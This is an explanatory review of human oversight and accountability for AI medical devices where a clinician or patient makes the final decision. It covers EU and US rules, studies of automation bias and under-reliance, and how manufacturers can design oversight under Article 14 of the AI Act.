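# Accountability and human oversight of AI medical devices when a clinician or patient makes the final decision

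## The devices, the people and the rules

AI medical devices use a trained model to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Many of them only show information, called the output, to a clinician or patient, who is the final decision-maker. For example, a radiologist looks at a brain scan that the software has flagged, or someone with diabetes reads a suggested insulin dose and decides whether to inject it.

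Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators all rely on the clinician or patient who makes the final decision to catch the device's mistakes. This check works only if that person can tell a wrong output from a right one and is in a position to act on that judgment. When the check fails and a patient is harmed, someone has to explain what happened, and the same party or another may have to pay compensation.

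### When software is a medical device

In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 (MDR) treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose in humans, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. US law uses a broadly similar test. An app that estimates the carbohydrate in a photographed meal is therefore a medical device if the company sells it to people with diabetes for working out insulin doses, but a wellness product if the company sells it to people who are curious about their diet. A general chatbot that a doctor asks about a dose normally falls outside the definition, because its maker did not offer it for that use.

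The intended purpose (in US law, intended use) is what the manufacturer says the device is for, including who should use it and on which patients. Under the MDR, it comes from the label, the instructions for use, the sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, so a claim in an advertisement counts even if it goes beyond the instructions. The intended purpose also limits what the evidence covers. If a manufacturer tested its software with radiologists reading scans of adults, those tests do not show that it is safe for a junior doctor in an emergency department to use it to rule out a bleed in a child.

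Devices produce several kinds of output, which leave the user with different amounts of work. The user still has to interpret a measurement, such as the volume of a lung nodule. With a score, such as a 0 to 100 risk of sepsis, the user has to decide how high is too high. With a flag, the manufacturer has already made that decision by choosing the cut-off above which the flag appears. Other devices draw an outline on an image or write a draft report. A recommendation goes furthest because it names the action, and the user may not be able to see the steps that led to it.

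### Who is involved, and who answers to whom

The manufacturer is the company that places the device on the market; the EU's AI Act calls it the provider. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority, typically a hospital. A patient who uses an app at home is a lay user, not a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A device on a patient's phone may therefore have no one between the manufacturer and the decision, whereas in a hospital an organisation is there to train staff and check logs.

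Public authorities enforce the rules on medical devices. In the EU, they share this work with notified bodies, independent organisations that inspect riskier devices before sale. Clinicians answer separately to the bodies that license them.

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let a person understand, question, disregard or stop an AI system in time to prevent harm. The person overseeing the system is not automatically to blame in law when oversight fails. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision or a product to patients, employers, regulators or courts. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate someone who suffered harm. Professional discipline is a separate process in which a licensing body decides whether a clinician is fit to practise.

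Suppose a radiologist misses a bleed that the software also failed to flag. The hospital owes the family an account of what happened. A court may order the hospital, the radiologist or (under product liability law) the manufacturer to pay damages. The licensing body may investigate the radiologist's conduct, and the device regulator may investigate the software. Any of these can happen without the others. If a colleague spots the bleed an hour later and the patient is fine, there is probably no harm to compensate, but the hospital still has to explain why the bleed was missed at first.

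### Two invented devices

The first example is software that flags head CT scans that may show bleeding. A radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not, and writes the report. Of 1,000 scans, 100 contain a bleed. The software flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 clear scans.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

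Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of clear scans that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Only half of the flags are correct, because the software flags 90 scans with bleeds and 90 clear ones. A manufacturer would probably put the sensitivity and specificity in its brochure, and a busy reader could wrongly conclude that a flag is correct nine times in ten.

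Of the software's 180 flags, 90 are correct, or 50%. The radiologist needs this figure much more than the sensitivity, because she sees a flag and has to decide what it means. She also needs to know how many scans without a flag have a bleed, which is 10 out of 820, or about 1.2%. A flag therefore raises the chance of a bleed from 10% to 50%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1.2%, which is useful to her but doesn't settle whether the patient has a bleed.

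The 50% also depends on how common bleeds are. Suppose the same software, with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, is used at a hospital where only 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed. It would flag 18 of those 20 scans and 98 of the 980 clear ones, so only 18 of its 116 flags, under 16%, would be right.

The other device is a phone app for people who inject insulin. The user photographs a meal, and the app estimates how much carbohydrate it contains and suggests a dose. If a user needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, the app suggests six units for a meal it estimates at 60 grams. If the meal contains only 30 grams, that is twice the right dose for the food, and too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. The user has no clinical training and no second reader, but she may know things the photo doesn't show, such as that the drink is sugar-free or that she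 will put half the rice back in the pan.

### Two ways to get the check wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. With the CT device, it can lead the radiologist to miss a bleed she would have noticed unaided, because the device did not flag it, or to report a bleed that is not there because the device flagged one.

The opposite fault is rejecting a correct output, which researchers often call under-reliance. The CT device can lead to this too. A radiologist who finds that half the flags are false may start to dismiss flags quickly, including some of those for the 90 real bleeds.

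The software's output is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 scans (10 missed bleeds and 90 false flags) and right on the other 900. A radiologist who always agreed with it would reproduce all 100 errors, so her check would add nothing. An override, meaning a decision that departs from the output, would correct an error on any of those 100 scans but introduce one on any of the other 900, and she is not told which scans are which. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A general instruction to trust the software less does not produce this, and may well lead her to reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones.

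### The European Union: two laws at once

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021, although some older devices may stay on sale under transitional terms until the end of 2027 or 2028. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low to high risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally starts at class IIa, and manufacturers of devices in class IIa or higher need a notified body.

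The notified body also matters under the second law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain listed product laws and that product needs a third-party assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices meet both conditions, except for a narrow group of self-certified devices, such as some in class I. Both invented devices would be high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, record-keeping and risk management, and Article 14 requires that they be designed so that people can effectively oversee them.

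Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, reported that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

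A plan to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act caused more argument than the delay. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by a Section A law, such as the MDR, must meet the high-risk duties directly. For products covered by a Section B law, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the product law has to supply equivalent rules. During the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament backed moving medical devices to Section B. The trade association MedTech Europe says this would have given its members a single, streamlined route to compliance. The campaign group Health Action International argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into the device rules would not fix this.

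The member states refused. A negotiating paper of 17 April 2026 recorded "no support in the Council" for such a radical change (Council of the EU, 2026). The final text moved only machinery to Section B. Parliament accepted the compromise in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Medical devices therefore remain under both laws.

To spare manufacturers duplicate duties, the Commission must adopt acts by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act duties where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The acts can limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include Article 14 on human oversight, but the MDR has no article devoted to oversight, so it is hard to see what the Commission would call equivalent. Article 26, which sets out what deployers must do, is not included, so a hospital should not expect the acts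 to reduce its own duties.

There is also a grace period. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of the CT device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model after that date without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If the manufacturer retrains the software every few months, whether it keeps this exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

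| Date | Step in the EU |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | The MDR applies |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines due on meeting both sets of rules together |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts due on overlapping duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older systems intended for public authorities |

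### A reform that could reopen the question

The settlement may not last until 2028. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of the MDR and the related regulation on laboratory tests. The proposal would also amend the AI Act's Annex I, according to its full title as listed by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). According to Taylor Wessing, device law would become the main framework and the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. The member states rejected much the same outcome in April, in a different bill. The proposal would also change how the MDR classifies software, according to Al-Faruque's (2026) report from an industry conference, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*.

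This time some governments are more receptive. The Council of the EU's progress report of 5 June 2026, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), notes that several delegations support a single framework for AI devices, while some want to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The member states appear to have reached a position too, since TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection bodies, has criticised it in *Medizinprodukte*, warning of safety gaps from fewer independent checks. None of this is law. In June,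 Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, and Parliament and the Council must still agree on one text.

The effect on human oversight depends a good deal on what would replace the AI Act's duties and when. The regulation that moved machinery to Section B also required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, to avoid a gap. A medical device reform with a similar obligation would answer part of the campaigners' objection. It might not answer the part about hospitals, because the MDR mostly regulates manufacturers, and the duties on deployers such as hospitals come from the AI Act.

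### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a device may go on sale and what its labelling must contain. Some decision-support software for clinicians is not regulated as a device, depending partly on whether the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise. State law governs most malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals, so the same mistake with the same software can lead to different results in different states.

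The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that were based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, and reform is still under discussion.

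## How clinicians use model output: the evidence

To judge whether a clinician's check of a model's output works, we need to know what the clinician would have decided alone and whether the output was right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After reading its answer and citations, the physicians could change their own answers.

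Accuracy among the 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. Two other rates matter more for oversight. Physicians ended up with the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were initially wrong and CORA was right, and they kept their right answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. Perfect reliance would score 100% on both rates, while copying CORA every time would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The physicians were clearly using their judgment, but it failed them about a third of the time in both situations. A manufacturer can measure the same two rates for its own device.

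Most other experiments capture only one of these failures.

### Following wrong advice

Keeping a right answer two times in three is a good deal better than radiologists managed in an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image was a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. There was no such product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

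| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers are alarming, but the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so we can't tell how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The radiologists also used the system for only one session, and a product that got 12 of 40 mammograms wrong would probably lose its users' trust within a week or two.

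Experience protected readers from false AI marks more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Each group was very small, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are unaffected by false marks.

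In a much larger experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) sent 457 US hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked what was causing each patient's breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by about three percentage points. A deliberately biased model, which, for example, leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was old, lowered accuracy by 11 points.

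Training did not fully protect physicians from wrong AI advice in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its answers critically. All of them could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group whose advice was sound. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

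Model output can also change a clinician's confidence without changing her decision, which is harder to spot in a log. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, they gave mixed reasons, sometimes that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A resident who does this may feel that two readers have agreed, although she has not looked at the image again.

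All of these researchers planted errors, or picked cases where the AI had made them, and then counted how many went uncorrected. There is less evidence from real clinics, and it is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and passed its assessment to the specialist. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes should have looked different from those of colleagues who had no chatbot, but a statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This counts against wholesale copying, though the analysis would probably not detect a specialist who adopted one wrong diagnosis in fifty.

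### Ignoring correct advice

The opposite failure appeared in the largest trial of a language model in ordinary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The assistant checked their notes as they typed and flagged anything it classified as wrong or harmful with a red alert, which they were free to ignore.

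Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 of the assistant's recommendations as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified in just 284 cases. The officers saw the patients in person and may sometimes have had reasons they did not record, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the other 716.

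The patients did about equally well in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The assistant did improve the written records, including diagnoses and treatment plans. One plausible reason that patients' health did not measurably improve too is that officers did not always follow the assistant's advice. Another is that most patients in primary care recover anyway, which leaves little room for improvement.

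Earlier trials with an older model, GPT-4, had similar results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use the chatbot. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with it and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access got almost no benefit from a model that was better at the task. In a later trial by the same group, on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that they did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone.

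Agarwal and colleagues studied professional radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet on average its predictions did not make them more accurate. The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between the radiologist and, say, a blood test would be.

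To allow for these shared errors, the radiologist would need to know which kinds of image she and the model both tend to misread.

### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can catch a device's errors only while she can still do the task herself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that routine AI use erodes this ability at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres still did some examinations without the software after introducing it, and the researchers compared these with examinations from before. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without the software in the three months after.

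A fall of six points is large, and the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, a few months of use were enough to make experts worse at a skill they had practised for years.

But the study did not assign patients or doctors at random. The 648 patients did not get AI at a time when it was available, and they may have differed from the 795 who came before, perhaps by having fewer adenomas to find. The centres also became much busier. They did almost 1,400 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

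The study is best read as a reason to run a randomized trial. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for six months, then test them all without it. Until then, hospitals have reason to monitor how well their doctors perform without the software, but they have no good estimate of how much skill those doctors might lose or how quickly.

### Where clinicians and AI did better together

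The strongest evidence for combining clinicians with AI comes from MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden. Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, an AI system first scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists made every decision to call a woman back.

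Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists and about the same rate of false alarms. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate does not by itself show a benefit. The more important measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that radiologists missed. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that the AI group did no worse.

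MASAI used AI both to give radiologists a score and to select which examinations would get a second reading. Some of the gain may have come from directing radiologists' attention to where it was most useful. The trial therefore supports the whole arrangement, and is much weaker evidence about a hospital that buys similar software and changes nothing else.

Simply adding AI to a doctor's normal task brings real but uneven gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. By contrast, Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports on a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The time saved is useful, but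 this result does not justify buying the software as a safety measure.

### When the AI alone is more accurate

Recent comparisons cast doubt on whether the clinician has something to add, which all of this assumes. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before it gives a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

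A study of real emergency patients in Boston, also published in *Science*, found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model using the patients' records reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

These scores are for AI alone and physicians alone, so they don't show whether a physician who saw MAI-DxO's diagnosis before making the final decision would score above or below 83%. A clinician's final decisions are more accurate than the AI's output only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. In the dermatology experiment, the published figures imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians who saw it were right in 608. They made the right decision in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but the wrong one in 67 where it was right. They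 did much better than they had alone, but worse than if they had accepted every answer.

The more accurate a device is, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on its output. The invented CT software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans. If the radiologist corrects 60 of those errors, she improves on the software as long as she wrongly rejects fewer than 60 of the 900 correct outputs, or one in 15. If a new version is wrong on only 20 scans and she still catches 60% of the errors, she corrects 12. To improve on that version, she has to wrongly reject fewer than 12 of the 980 correct outputs, or about one in 80. She could therefore go from improving the results to making them worse, even if she works just as carefully as before.

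This count weights all errors equally, although a missed bleed can kill and a false flag usually wastes a few minutes. A radiologist who catches five bleeds the device missed and wrongly dismisses no real ones may be well worth having even if she adds 20 false alarms. So a device could be more accurate than the clinician and still be safer when she makes the final decision, provided she is good at catching the dangerous errors. This can be tested for a given device, and the manufacturer ought to do so.

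A clinician is most likely to contribute when she has information the model lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists performed better when they could see the patient's clinical history, which the model had not used. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that, unless radiologists stop making the two mistakes described above, it would usually be best to give each case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. This would be a radical change for medicine because it would remove the human check from the cases where the model seems most certain, and any confident errors there would reach the patient.

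Another trial offers some support for their pessimism. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested two ways for clinicians and AI to work together on diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium*, both worked better than conventional resources, but collaboration was not clearly better than the AI alone.

### What simulated cases leave out

MAI-DxO's 83% is a test result and shouldn't be read as a forecast for a hospital ward. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model then grades the diagnosis.

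The design fixes a weakness of older tests, which provided all the relevant facts at the start. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found only eight that might be a problem, none of which gave away the diagnosis. In a simulation, researchers can also plant dangerous errors and see who catches them without hurting anyone, which they couldn't do in a hospital study.

But the gatekeeper answers every question promptly and in clinical language, whereas patients forget things, contradict themselves and leave out drugs they are embarrassed to mention. Much of a doctor's skill lies in getting usable information from them, and the test doesn't measure that skill. The physicians also worked alone, though a generalist would normally consult a specialist about a puzzling patient. And each case was in the journal because someone eventually found a diagnosis worth publishing. A system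 that looks for rare diseases in everyone would do well on such cases but might do harm in a clinic where most patients have common illnesses.

Reader studies have a milder version of this problem. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in typical screening. A radiologist who finds cancer in half the cases is unlikely to read mammograms as she would after a long day of normal ones.

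Good advice can also fail to reach the patient, as may have happened in the Kenyan clinics. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Using real patients will address a limitation of the earlier test, in which a gatekeeper supplied tidy information. But as described, the study will still compare the AI with physicians, so it will not show what happens when a physician sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

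### What changed how much clinicians relied on the output

Hospital staff mention time pressure more than any other condition, but there is little evidence on its effects. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study tested only one task, with few participants. In practice, lack of time may matter more because it prevents clinicians from checking the advice at all. The physicians in Goh's second trial needed extra minutes to benefit from GPT-4, while a typical consultation in the Kenyan clinics lasted 11 minutes with or without the assistant.

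*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. A radiologist can look at the spot that CT software has marked, but a doctor who sees a sepsis risk of 74 out of 100 has nothing comparable to look at.

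It is less certain whether clinicians should form their own opinion before reading the output. Many people recommend this because it gives the clinician something to compare the output with, but Everett and colleagues found that AI helped whether it gave the first opinion or the second. With a chatbot, the clinician's opinion can also influence the answer, so a doctor who types in her suspected diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may partly get her own back. A 2026 paper on this problem is titled *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*.

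Developers have mostly looked to explanations to improve how clinicians use model output. The explanation is usually a heat map that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model, and the results have been disappointing. When the 35 neurosurgeons saw a heat map as well as the prediction, their accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.5%, which could easily be chance. Jabbour and colleagues gave some clinicians heat maps that should have exposed the biased model, since they highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. Accuracy still fell by 9 points with the maps, compared with 11 without them, and that difference could also be chance. Clinicians tend to like heat maps. In a survey of 97 clinicians covered by the imaging review, respondents rated one common type as easy to understand and trustworthy. Raising clinicians' trust without improving their accuracy is a problem when a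 device's output is sometimes wrong.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not whether the model's conclusion was right. A citation should be more useful, because the clinician can read the source and judge for herself. In the dermatology experiment, CORA was right more often when physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer (92.9% of questions) than when they did not (65.8%). But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for the wrong answer.

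The numbers are small, and the effect could run the other way, since a physician who already finds CORA's answer convincing may read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues could settle this by randomly attaching supportive and irrelevant sources to the same wrong answers. Meanwhile, a manufacturer that adds citations to its device should check how often a source appears to support a wrong output, because those are the errors the clinician is least likely to catch.

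## Deciding what the human has to do

The manufacturer needs to settle the final decision-maker's role before anyone designs a screen, because which of the device's errors she can catch depends largely on when she sees the output and how much of the decision it leaves to her. For the CT software, a usable description of the role might be that a radiologist reads every scan within an hour, looks through all of it before she sees any marks, and finds most of the bleeds that the software missed. That is specific enough for an engineer to build a screen for the role and for a tester to find out whether radiologists perform it, whereas "the radiologist reviews the result" is too vague.

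### Five roles for the same software

The least intrusive option is to reorder the worklist. The software moves flagged scans to the top without marking the images, so patients with a flagged bleed get a report sooner and the radiologist still reads every scan herself. She can catch nearly everything she would catch unaided, but she can't undo the delay to a bleed that the software missed. If ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes, a scan that drops from first place to last waits 54 minutes longer. She may also start hurrying through the bottom of the list, where bleeds are rare.

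If the software instead marks suspicious areas while she reads, it saves her some searching and may lead her to a small bleed she would have missed. She can check a false mark by looking at the spot, but a bleed the software misses is much harder to catch, because nothing prompts her to look for it and the marks draw her attention elsewhere.

Software can also act as a second reader, showing nothing until the radiologist has recorded her own opinion. This gives her the best chance of finding what the software missed. It also records her opinion before and after she sees the software's output, which the manufacturer can use to measure how much she relies on it. Reading this way takes longer, though, because she has to reopen scans she had finished, and half of the flags that send her back are false. A hurried radiologist can also defeat the purpose by entering a token first opinion. Given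 Everett's results, the manufacturer should also test whether it matters if the radiologist gives her opinion before or after seeing the output.

A device that recommends one action is quick to use and can help people who lack the expertise to work out the answer themselves. But the user can catch only errors that clash with something she already knows. Someone with diabetes would notice a suggestion of 60 units of insulin, but probably not a suggestion of six units when the right dose is three. If the app also displays its estimate that the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, she can at least check that against the food packet.

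Finally, a device can act unless someone stops it. The CT software might page the stroke team unless the radiologist cancels within two minutes. This makes sense when delay is more dangerous than a false alarm and people can reverse the action. But the radiologist has only those two minutes to notice an error, probably while doing something else.

The manufacturer of the CT software could move flagged scans up the worklist and hide the software's marks on each scan until the radiologist has read it. Patients with flagged scans would get their reports sooner, and the radiologist would still search each image without prompts. Her reading would not be fully independent, because she would soon learn that the scans at the top of the list are flagged.

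### The five abilities in Article 14

In the EU, the role chosen for the human will have to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness among those requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't use a radiologist's review to excuse a poorly tested model.

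The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the manufacturer to supply the system so that the people overseeing it have five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected performance. The radiologist should know that half the flags are false and which bleeds the software tends to miss, such as a thin layer of blood against the skull. Monitoring is harder for her alone. If she reads 50 scans a week, she sees about five bleeds, so a fall in the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean one more unflagged bleed every two weeks. She would be unlikely to notice this, so someone has to pool the results of many radiologists.

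The people overseeing the device must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not reliably prevent it. Even a long course did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial, so a warning on the login screen probably won't help much. Hiding the AI's marks until the radiologist has read the scan is more promising, because it does not depend on her resisting a bias she may not notice.

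The people overseeing the device must be able to interpret its output correctly. For the CT software, that includes allowing for how common bleeds are at the radiologist's own hospital. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, but nothing in it makes a heat map sufficient.

They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Almost any software that leaves the decision to a person formally meets this requirement, but in practice small amounts of effort affect whether people use these options. If the radiologist can accept a flag with one click but has to type a reason for dismissing it, she will probably accept more of the 90 false flags. Being able to reverse an output also helps little once someone has acted on it irreversibly, for example by injecting insulin.

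Lastly, they must be able to intervene or to stop the system and leave it in a safe state. The CT software is easy to switch off, but then no scan has a flag, and a radiologist who doesn't know the software is off may be reassured by the missing flags. In a safe state, the worklist would return to order of arrival and display a notice that the software is not running.

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so it does not oblige a hospital to have a second radiologist check each output. Its wording also fits the insulin app poorly, because the five abilities depend on the manufacturer supplying the system to a deployer, and a patient at home is not a deployer. The manufacturer still has a general duty to design the app so that people can effectively oversee it.

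### What to build in and what to leave to the hospital

Under Article 14, the manufacturer can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. It can use either or both, provided they match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It must identify the measures before sale, so the hospital should not have to devise them itself.

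| Aim | Built into the CT software | Left to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the radiologist's own reading | Hide marks until she records an opinion | Allow enough time to read each scan first |
| Notice a fall in accuracy | Log each output next to the final report | Have someone review the logs and act on them |
| Make disagreement easy | Take one click to accept or dismiss a flag | Never penalise a radiologist merely for disagreeing |
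| Cope with a breakdown | Show that the software is off | Have enough staff to manage without it |

Measures built into the device work the same way at every hospital and at all hours, while measures left to the hospital can lapse without the manufacturer knowing. Suppose the manufacturer's risk assessment assumes that a radiologist searches every scan carefully, but a hospital gives her two minutes per scan. The assessment is then wrong for that hospital, even though the software is the same. A manufacturer should therefore build in every measure that software can enforce and leave to the hospital only those that depend on staffing, training and management. Article 26 gives deployers duties too, but these don't help if the manufacturer has chosen measures that a typical hospital can't carry out.

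### When US law relies on the clinician's review

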